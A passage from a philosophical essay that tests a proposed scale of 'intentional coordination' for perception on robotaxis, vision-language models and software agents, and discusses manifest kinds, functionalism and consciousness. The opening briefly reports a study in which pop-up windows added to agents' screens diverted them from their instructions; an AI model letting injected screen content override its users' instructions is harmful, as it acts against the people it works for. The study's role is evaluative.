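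It is less certain that AI agents have the power of veto. In 2024, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang added pop-up windows to the screens that several agents were using, and the agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help much. This is strong evidence of bypassing in those agents, because the pop-ups controlled what they did despite their instructions. Newer agents may resist better, so the range for agents in general must be 0 to 4.

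An AI agent usually waits for a user to give it a task, then carries out dozens of steps without further help. That could justify 2 points for self-prompting, or 4 if we treat the task as Stanbury treats the car's programming.

### Visual information that models encode but don't use

Success on computer tasks doesn't show that an agent uses everything its visual system registers. A vision-language model has a visual encoder, which turns an image into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to answer questions. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues looked for information that the encoder captures but the full model doesn't use in its answers. They gave the full model tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer, or matching a marked point in one picture to the corresponding point in another. They then tried to solve the same tasks from the encoder's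 numbers, without the language model.

The encoders did much better than the complete models, which performed close to chance on some tasks even though the answer was easy to recover from their own encoders. The researchers traced most of the problem to the language model, which received the information but didn't use it effectively.

This is the clearest example of the distinction Stanbury wants to draw. With blindsight, researchers have to infer from behaviour that the brain has information that is unavailable to the person. In a vision-language model, they can read the information out of one part and check whether the rest of the system can use it.

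In another 2025 study, *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to a logo that normally has three, and asked models to count. The models averaged about 17% accuracy across seven kinds of image, and often gave the answer that was right for the familiar version. Their background knowledge seems to have overridden the picture instead of combining with it. But unlike Fu's experiment, this one doesn't establish that the encoder had registered the extra stripe.

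Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the exact results may not hold for current ones. The studies still show why a system needs a separate integration score for each kind of content. An agent might read the words on a button and use them well, but not use the distance to an object in a photograph at all. For screenshots in general, 2 to 4 points is reasonable, which gives the agent a total of 10 to 20.

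### An agent without senses

Many language-model agents never receive an image. An agent that repairs software can work entirely in text, reading files and error messages and typing commands. If it reads that a program has failed because a file is missing, it can search for the file, restore a copy or change the program so that the file is no longer needed. It can also decide against a command that would fix the error but delete a user's work.

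By the same reasoning, this agent scores 4 for flexible behaviour, 2 to 4 for goal-direction and self-prompting, and 0 to 4 for veto. It also scores a firm 4 for integration, because the doubts about unused visual information don't apply to it.

| System | Integration | Flexible | Goal-directed | Veto | Self-prompting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 0–4 | 0 | 0–6 |
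| Robots like those in *LIBERO-PRO* | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–12 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 14–20 |
| Agent using screenshots | 2–4 | 4 | 2–4 | 0–4 | 2–4 | 10–20 |
| Agent using only text | 4 | 4 | 2–4 | 0–4 | 2–4 | 12–20 |

Taking away the agent's images raises its lowest score. Without them, the agent could also score exactly 16, with the same individual scores as Stanbury's example of a bare pass. But it has no eyes, ears or cameras, and it would be strange to say it perceives anything the way a pedestrian perceives a car.

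A system can score highly for content it hasn't perceived, because the indicators measure how it uses the content and not where the content came from. If a friend phones to say that a bridge is closed, you can combine the news with what you know, choose another route and resist the habit of driving the usual way. You would score highly for the content "the bridge is closed" without having seen the bridge. You would score just as highly if you remembered the closure from last week.

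This isn't a problem when Stanbury uses the test within Burge's framework, because Burge separately requires perception to be sensory and to involve constancy. But in his final chapter, Stanbury says that once we identify intentional coordination, we don't need to check whether the state is individual-level, is sensory or involves constancy. His definition of perception still requires the input to be an external stimulus, but whether that excludes the text agent depends on what counts as a stimulus. On a broad reading, an error message qualifies because it comes from outside the agent and causes a response.

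He could narrow "external stimulus" to something that affects a sense organ or sensor. That would exclude the text agent, but it would also bring back the sensory condition he had set aside. The screenshot agent would then be a borderline case, because a screenshot is an image, but the computer produces it without a camera.

Constancy might help with borderline cases. A screenshot agent that recognises the same button in different sizes, colours and screen positions does something like recognising a car at two distances. A text agent can work out that two file paths lead to the same file, but that is more like knowing that two names belong to one person.

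The simplest way to repair the test is to check for sensing and constancy before adding up any points. A Waymo car would probably qualify for scoring, since it tracks objects as they move and as its view of them changes. An image classifier that recognises objects from different angles might also qualify, but it would then score too few points to pass. The text agent wouldn't be scored. The check would have to apply to each piece of content separately, because some of the car's content doesn't come from its sensors. If its only information about a kerb comes from its map, the car remembers the kerb rather than perceiving it.

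### Which system is the individual

It was already hard to say where the individual ends with a spider in its web, and it is harder with software. Thousands of copies of one language model may run at once, and a single agent may hand parts of its task to other agents. Waymo's cars all run the same software, and each car has parts that can override one another.

Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that an agent shouldn't keep undermining itself. In his example, a hungry guest at a buffet who also cares what friends think has to weigh food against status in a fairly stable way, because eating greedily one minute and trying to impress people the next would achieve neither goal. Agents therefore need mechanisms that keep their goals and actions reasonably consistent, and they need them more as their ways of pursuing goals become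 more complex.

Shea treats this coherence as a matter of degree and accepts that people are often incoherent. He also thinks that accounts of agency based purely on behaviour already require some coherence, since we can only attribute goals when behaviour forms a pattern. Accounts based on real internal representations of goals have to add coherence as a separate requirement. Stanbury's final version of the test is closer to the behavioural accounts, because it depends on how a system appears to an expert observer. But none of the five indicators covers whether a system's actions work against each other, so a scorer could overlook such conflicts.

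Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the San Francisco power cut, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. On Shea's criterion, the fleet showed little unity of purpose that day, while each car was still trying to complete its own journey, so the individual, if there is one, is the car.

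A car's validation layer strengthens the case for counting the car as a single individual. The layer stops the system from choosing a path that would defeat its aim of arriving without a collision, which is the kind of mechanism Shea has in mind. This is also a reason to count the layer's interventions as the car's own veto rather than outside interference.

It is harder to decide whether a remote assistant is part of the individual. If the assistant in Austin was part of it, the individual misperceived the bus. If the assistant was outside it, the car perceived the bus and believed a false report. The second description fits better because the assistant wasn't driving and the car, at least by design, could have rejected the assistant's report.

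For language models, availability gives much the same result as unity of purpose. What one copy reads on a screenshot isn't available to another copy working for a different user, so the two don't share a perception even though they run on the same model. There is some reason to treat a group of copies working on one project as the individual if they pass information to each other and something settles conflicts between their goals, but not if two of them keep undoing each other's changes to a file.

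### Evaluating awareness instead

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose evaluating artificial systems for awareness, by which they mean the ability to process, store, retrieve and use information in pursuit of goals. They distinguish this from consciousness and say it doesn't require a unified subject, so they don't have to identify an individual.

They set four requirements for an evaluation. It should suit the setting in which the system works, measure several dimensions separately, apply equally to a single machine or a group, and predict performance on particular tasks while also revealing more general abilities. They suggest five dimensions:

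- spatial awareness, such as finding a route
- temporal awareness, such as anticipating what comes next
- self-awareness, in the limited sense of monitoring one's own physical state
- metacognitive awareness, such as knowing when to ask for help
- agentive awareness, such as recognising which actions are possible

The assessment gives each system a profile rather than a total score. Both a medical image classifier and a swarm of delivery robots can have profiles, although the ones Meertens and colleagues draw for such systems are hypothetical. A thermostat doesn't count as aware, because it can't adapt its response to temperature or combine temperature readings with other information.

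This method handles some problems better than Stanbury's scale. It gives no total, so strength in one area can't hide a complete lack of ability in another. An ability has to be reliable across a range of conditions, so a robot that succeeds only when every object is in its usual place would get little credit. The method also doesn't assume that more information is always better. In an experiment that Meertens and colleagues describe, a robot swarm moved boxes using either rough or exact information about where they were, and could either only detect faults in its robots or both detect and diagnose them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds wasn't the most efficient.

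The method can't replace a test of perception. It can be applied to language models that receive only text, and it even suggests that social or cultural awareness might matter more for them. That isn't a flaw in a theory of awareness, but a good profile therefore doesn't show whether a system perceives. Nor does it show whose perception it would be. The proposal is also at an early stage, since Meertens and colleagues leave the choice of tasks and measurements to whoever evaluates a particular system.

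Their advice to use many varied tasks would still improve Stanbury's test. Researchers could test a Waymo car with stopped school buses seen from different angles, in heavy rain and with other vehicles driving past. In some trials, a remote assistant would give the car a false answer while the stop arms were plainly visible. Others would use flooded roads, both fast and slow. A car that waited for the bus despite the false answer, and stopped for deep water at any speed, would deserve 4 points for veto, which would raise its lowest total from 14 to 16, enough to pass.

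## Whether passing the test is the same as perceiving

Intentional coordination could be evidence of perceiving, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, or it could be what makes something a perceiver, as having three straight sides makes a figure a triangle. If it is only evidence, a driverless car could have it and still perceive nothing, but if it is what makes something a perceiver, any car that really has it perceives.

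In his last chapter, Stanbury makes the stronger claim that when we recognise intentional coordination, we learn something about perception's "essential nature", not just how to detect it. The five indicators are still only evidence of intentional coordination. He also says that someone could accept the stronger claim while rejecting his earlier argument about which states belong to the individual, so the claim needs its own defence.

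### Statues and snow

The defence begins with manifest kinds, an idea Stanbury takes from the philosopher Mark Johnston. We identify the members of a manifest kind, such as rings, by how they appear. A natural kind, such as gold, by contrast, exists in nature whether or not anyone notices it, and scientists may have to discover what its members have in common. If you roll a gold ring into a ball, you still have all the gold but no longer have a ring. A block of marble becomes a statue only when it has the right form.

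Johnston argues that snow and water vapour are manifest kinds too:

1. Suppose that water is the very same thing as H₂O.
2. Then snow is also the very same thing as H₂O, and so is water vapour.
3. Things that are the same as a third thing are the same as each other, so snow is water vapour.

The conclusion is absurd, so Johnston rejects the first step. H₂O makes up snow only when it takes a certain form, just as marble makes up a statue only when it takes a certain form. Stanbury suggests that the states Burge describes might likewise make up perception only when they manifest as intentional coordination.

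There are several ways to resist the argument. Needham (2000) points out that "water" can mean either a substance or just its liquid form, and ice is water only in the first sense. *Varieties of the Manifest* makes a similar point about people. The young and the old are both persons, but it doesn't follow that the young are old. "Snow is H₂O" might likewise just describe what sort of stuff snow is. Phillips, who also uses Johnston's argument, admits that it isn't decisive.

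Even if the argument works, it proves less than Stanbury needs. *Varieties of the Manifest* distinguishes weakly manifest kinds, for which the right appearance is necessary, from strongly manifest kinds, for which it is also sufficient. Snow seems to be only weakly manifest, since foam on a film set can look exactly like it. Stanbury says that something perceives if and only if intentional coordination can appear, so he needs perception to be strongly manifest.

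Statues are a better example for his view. He says it would be odd for something to look like a statue without being one. But street performers who paint themselves silver and stand still do look like statues, so even with statues there can be more to find out than how something looks.

Stanbury also borrows from the philosopher Scott Soames's *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds* (2004), which uses "manifest kind" differently. For Soames, manifest kinds are natural kinds we can encounter directly, such as water, tigers and the colour green. "Green" names whatever surface property causes green things to look alike to us, and scientists can discover what that property is. If "perception" worked like this, it would name the underlying cause of the appearance. A system that produced the same appearance another way wouldn't be perceiving, which is nearly the opposite of what Stanbury wants to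 show.

### Whether a blurred border rules out a natural kind

Stanbury has another reason for doubting that perception is a natural kind. Suppose one kind has the property *aa* and another has *bb*, but we keep finding cases in between that have *ab*. Any line we draw through the middle reflects our choice rather than a division in nature. He thinks there are similar in-between cases for perception and non-perception, and that even complete knowledge wouldn't reveal a sharp border.

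The argument depends on natural kinds having sharp borders. Stanbury takes this requirement from an encyclopedia entry that attributes it to the philosopher Brian Ellis. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* also describes accounts that reduce natural kinds to clusters of properties. Clusters can have borderline members, as Taylor says perception does. Tigers are a standard example of a natural kind, yet they evolved gradually, so there was presumably no first tiger. Few species would be natural kinds if natural kinds had to have sharp borders.

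Stanbury acknowledges this disagreement and addresses his argument only to people who insist on sharp borders. These people could still deny that the border is blurred, since some cases may be undecided only because nobody has run the right experiment, such as a test of DF's power of veto. They could also agree that perception isn't a natural kind without accepting that it is a manifest one. Phillips mentions that several psychological kinds might deserve the name "perception", or that none might.

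### Defining perception by what it does

To show that intentional coordination is the appearance that matters, Stanbury turns to functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular type of mental state is its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. He represents each role as a pair:

| State | Typical cause | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Tissue damage | Aversive behaviour |
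| Itch | Skin irritation | Scratching |
| Perception | External stimuli | Intentional coordination |

On his version of the view, it doesn't matter what performs the role. The hearts of people, birds and reptiles differ in structure, but they are all hearts because they pump blood. Computer chips could therefore perceive as well as brains can.

Perception does many things, so we need a way to decide which of them defines it. Common-sense functionalism says that the defining role is the one everyone implicitly recognises. Stanbury compares this knowledge to our knowledge of grammar, since most people can spot an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule. We also trust our lives to our understanding of other minds whenever we drive on a motorway, because we assume the other drivers want to stay alive. He thinks common sense is so successful that we should accept what it treats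 as essential.

That success only shows that we are good at predicting what people will do. A sailor can be good at predicting storms without knowing what a storm is. Stanbury also doesn't compare guiding action with its most serious rival at this point, which is giving us conscious experience. Many people would think that this is what defines perception. He says instead that perception would still be perception if philosophers stopped studying it, but not if it stopped helping creatures find their way around. This is a weak comparison, because few people would think that being studied by philosophers defines perception.

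What common sense says about perception is also partly an empirical question. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* tested the common philosophical assumption that you see an object only if it causes your experience. Participants rated how far they agreed that they would "see" the object in scenarios based on those of the philosopher H. P. Grice. Their answers didn't strongly support the assumption, and at most supported the weaker condition that nothing blocks the object. Ordinary judgements about the effects of seeing might also surprise philosophers. Stanbury reports no survey of judgements about either the cause or the effects.

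Stanbury adds support from evolution, citing Robert Briscoe and Patricia Churchland, who say that vision and nervous systems exist mainly to guide movement. Drayson, in *What is action-oriented perception?*, quotes the same passages but separates five claims that are easy to confuse. Perception might be geared to action because of how it evolved, because it shares mechanisms with action, because it presents things as climbable or edible, because it feels like an invitation to act, or because a perceiver must by nature be able to act. None of these implies another without further argument. The evolutionary evidence supports only the first claim, so it doesn't establish the last, which Stanbury needs.

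### The expert observer

A person doesn't stop perceiving when nobody is watching, so Stanbury says that perception has to be able to appear, in principle, to a suitably placed expert who has all the relevant information and the right means of detection. The expert has the skill described in Dennett's intentional systems theory, which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals. Locked-in patients meet this condition because the expert could notice their deliberate eye movements or use a brain scanner.

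This makes the definition more plausible, but it weakens the comparison with statues. We can tell that something is a ring by looking at it, whereas an expert with a brain scanner or a car's source code investigates hidden facts. If those facts can determine whether a system coordinates intentionally, we identify perception by how the system works as well as how it appears. Stanbury could drop manifest kinds and rely on functionalism alone, but he would then have to say which inner workings the role requires.

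### Phillips's rival appearance

Phillips also thinks perception could be a manifest kind, but says its manifest form is plausibly conscious experience. Psychologists may discover a type of state that sometimes occurs unconsciously. On his proposal, that state makes up perception only when it is conscious, just as H₂O makes up snow only when it has the right form. He could then accept the results of every experiment on unconscious processing and still hold that all perception is conscious.

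Phillips has in mind how perception appears to the perceiver, and Stanbury how it appears to someone else. Johnston's argument leaves open whose point of view counts, so it doesn't favour either. Phillips and Stanbury therefore both appeal to how people ordinarily think and talk.

Phillips points out that people usually defer to experts about whether something is gold, but are reluctant to accept that someone can perceive a thing without being aware of it. He also finds this reluctance among scientists, who call images hidden by flash suppression "invisible" and often put scare quotes around "see" when they discuss unconscious vision. Terms such as "blindsight" and "deaf-hearing" sound like contradictions.

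This is suggestive, but his evidence about ordinary people is a remark by the psychologist Martha Farah, not a survey. Scientists' usage is also mixed. Stanbury quotes Kentridge saying that people can perceive "unseen primes", which suggests that "see" is more closely tied to consciousness than "perceive". In cases like blindsight, patients seem to lack both awareness and the ability to use what they detect for their own purposes. If people are reluctant to say that these patients perceive, either lack could explain it.

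Stanbury's main evidence is his judgement about Person A. He says that if this man turned out to be a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves as we do but has no experience, we wouldn't take back the claim that he was perceiving. Phillips could reply that we made the claim only because we assumed the man was conscious. The man's behaviour would then be evidence of perceiving, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. Stanbury says that Phillips has the burden of proof because Phillips's view would require us to revise common sense, but they disagree about what the common-sense view is.

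A survey could help by asking people about cases where consciousness or control is present without the other, such as a car that avoids pedestrians but has no experience, and a person who vividly experiences a street but can't use the experience for anything. Saying that only the car perceived the street would support Stanbury, and saying that only the person did would support Phillips. People might also say that each perceives in one sense of the word but not in another, in which case common sense couldn't settle the dispute.

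Phillips's case doesn't depend on winning this argument. For most of his paper, he grants that perception is a psychological kind. He says that even then, a complete psychology would include a theory of consciousness, so it would identify a kind that corresponds to conscious perception. Someone who believes in unconscious perception would still have to explain why "perception" shouldn't refer to that kind.

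### Belief and memory

The example of the closed bridge showed that the role Stanbury gives to perception also fits memories and beliefs. Restoring the sensory condition would exclude memories, but not every belief. If someone looks out of the window, comes to believe that it is raining and takes an umbrella, light reaching their eyes caused the belief.

Common-sense functionalism offers a better reply, because it defines a mental state by its place in a whole network of causes and effects. What we see, for example, changes as we move our eyes and usually leads us to form beliefs. It can also stay the same when our beliefs change. In some visual illusions, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them and believe they are equal.

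These connections separate perception from belief and memory, but they make intentional coordination only one part of perception's role. A system that passed the test by using beliefs might lack the other parts. Intentional coordination would then not be sufficient for perceiving, even if every perceiver had it.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (1995) argues that conscious experience is what distinguishes the mental, and that philosophers overemphasise behaviour. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and keenly interested in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, but they cannot act and have no disposition to behave in any way. If they can see a storm coming, perceiving doesn't require the ability to act on what one perceives.

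The example fits what Susan Hurley called the input-output picture, in which perception is the mind's input and action is its output. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, compares this picture to photography. A photographer has to carry the camera somewhere, but the quality of the photograph doesn't depend on how the camera got there. If perception and action are related in this way, each should be possible in principle without the other.

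Stanbury doesn't discuss the Weather Watchers, but he has two possible replies. He could say that what they see is available for action and they lack only the means to act, like a locked-in patient. But a locked-in patient has lost a connection between brain and limbs that the Weather Watchers never had. We can imagine giving them limbs and the nerves to control them, but with enough new connections DF could also use the angle of the slot in any way she liked, and Stanbury denies that it is available to her now.

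His other reply is more promising because he counts mental acts as actions. A Weather Watcher who sees dark clouds might decide to study them and work out when the rain will arrive, which would be intentional coordination even though the Watcher doesn't move. To avoid this reply, Strawson's defenders would have to describe creatures who can't direct their thoughts or attention. It is less obvious that such creatures would perceive a storm, but if they had an experience just like ours when we see one, it isn't obvious that they wouldn't.

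Other philosophers deny that creatures like this could perceive objects in space. In *What do Weather Watchers See?* (2007), Thor Grünbaum and Søren Overgaard argue that perceiving spatial objects requires experience of one's own voluntary movements. Overgaard explains the connection in *Visual perception and self-movement* (2012) using a coffee cup. From where he sits, he can see only one side of the cup, yet it looks like a solid object with a back and an inside. Following Edmund Husserl and Noë, he thinks the hidden parts seem present because he has an implicit sense of how the view would change if he moved.

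However, Overgaard's 2012 conclusion is weaker than the earlier paper's. He says that a perceiver must understand itself as something that could move *or be moved*, and that it might acquire this understanding without ever having moved itself. A Weather Watcher that the wind had blown about might therefore qualify. He also allows that the idea of completely motionless creatures with visual experiences like ours may involve no outright contradiction, but he doubts that we can make full sense of how they could experience objects as being out in space.

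Ward argues in *Achieving Transparency* that the capacities for perceptual experience and intentional agency essentially depend on each other. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* attributes a similar view to Hurley, who held that the unity of our conscious perspective on the world depends on agency. If they are right, the Weather Watchers are impossible. That would help Stanbury, but he couldn't easily accept the view. If intentional agency also depends on perceptual experience, nothing could coordinate its actions intentionally without being conscious, which would rule out his unconscious driverless cars.

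### The right behaviour with the wrong workings

A system might also behave like a perceiver for the wrong reasons. Drayson describes how the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers that link particular sensors to particular movements. One layer might make a robot wander at random until it hits something. A second would then turn it until the way was clear, and a third would steer it towards a red light, overriding the wandering. An observer would see the robot go round obstacles to reach a goal and hold back from wandering off. But the layers do little more than switch one another on and off, and no part of the robot combines what they detect.

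Stanbury can say that this robot only seems to have intentional coordination. The signal from the light isn't available for any other purpose, as an expert would discover by changing the task or looking inside the robot.

Changing the task wouldn't always be enough. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Suppose a similar machine stored a movement for every possible sequence of sensor readings. Nobody could build it because the list would be too long, but it could cross a city exactly as Person A does. This machine perceives if perception's role is just to turn stimuli into suitable behaviour, but not if that role includes combining what the system senses with its memories and goals, because the machine only looks up stored movements.

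The second answer fits the indicators better, since they concern how a system uses what it represents. But it conflicts with Stanbury's remark that we needn't look beneath the appearance once we have identified intentional coordination, because we may have to look beneath it to make that identification.

### The action question and the consciousness question

Stanbury recommends asking two questions in order. The action question is whether the subject can use what it represents to coordinate its actions intentionally. If it can, he says that it perceives. The consciousness question is whether the subject is conscious, which determines whether its perception is conscious or unconscious. He concludes that jumping spiders perceive, but leaves open whether they are conscious. He concludes that driverless cars perceive without being conscious.

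A person with blindsight is conscious, but may not be conscious of the stripes in the blind field. We therefore have to ask whether a person or animal is conscious of the particular thing it represents, not just whether it is conscious. It is uncertain whether cars are conscious of anything.

Separating the questions lets researchers study control without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't refute Phillips, who could accept both questions and still insist that a subject perceives only if the answer to both is yes.

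Stanbury thinks the best place to look for unconscious perception in people and animals is near the threshold of 16 points. He suggests that the less intentional coordination there is, the less likely consciousness is to accompany it. A score of 16 would often suggest consciousness, but not decisively. He thinks a case of unconscious perception is worth looking for, but doesn't claim to have found one.

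That search would be difficult, because anyone who scored 16 for a hidden image would almost certainly pass the forced choice that Stanbury relies on to rule out awareness. Researchers would then have only the person's report of seeing nothing, and Stanbury leaves open how anyone could verify it.

A pass wouldn't establish consciousness on either philosopher's view. Stanbury thinks a system can perceive without being conscious. Phillips thinks we would have to know a system was conscious before we could say it perceived, whatever its score. A pass might still be some evidence of consciousness in an animal whose brain resembles ours, since in people this kind of control usually accompanies awareness. It would be weaker evidence in a machine that engineers had designed to behave in the required way.

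Passing the test also wouldn't establish moral status, which something has if its treatment matters for its own sake. Stanbury doesn't discuss this. Many philosophers think moral status depends on being able to suffer or enjoy things, which none of the indicators measures. A car could use what it senses to reach its destination without minding whether it got there. Even a conscious perceiver might have experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Those who think having goals matters morally in itself might give a pass more weight, but they would still need to explain why frustrating the car's goal harms the car rather than its passenger.

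Failing the test wouldn't show that a creature lacks moral status either. If the Weather Watchers could feel cold and dread a coming storm, it would be wrong to leave them out in it, even if they could do nothing about what they saw.
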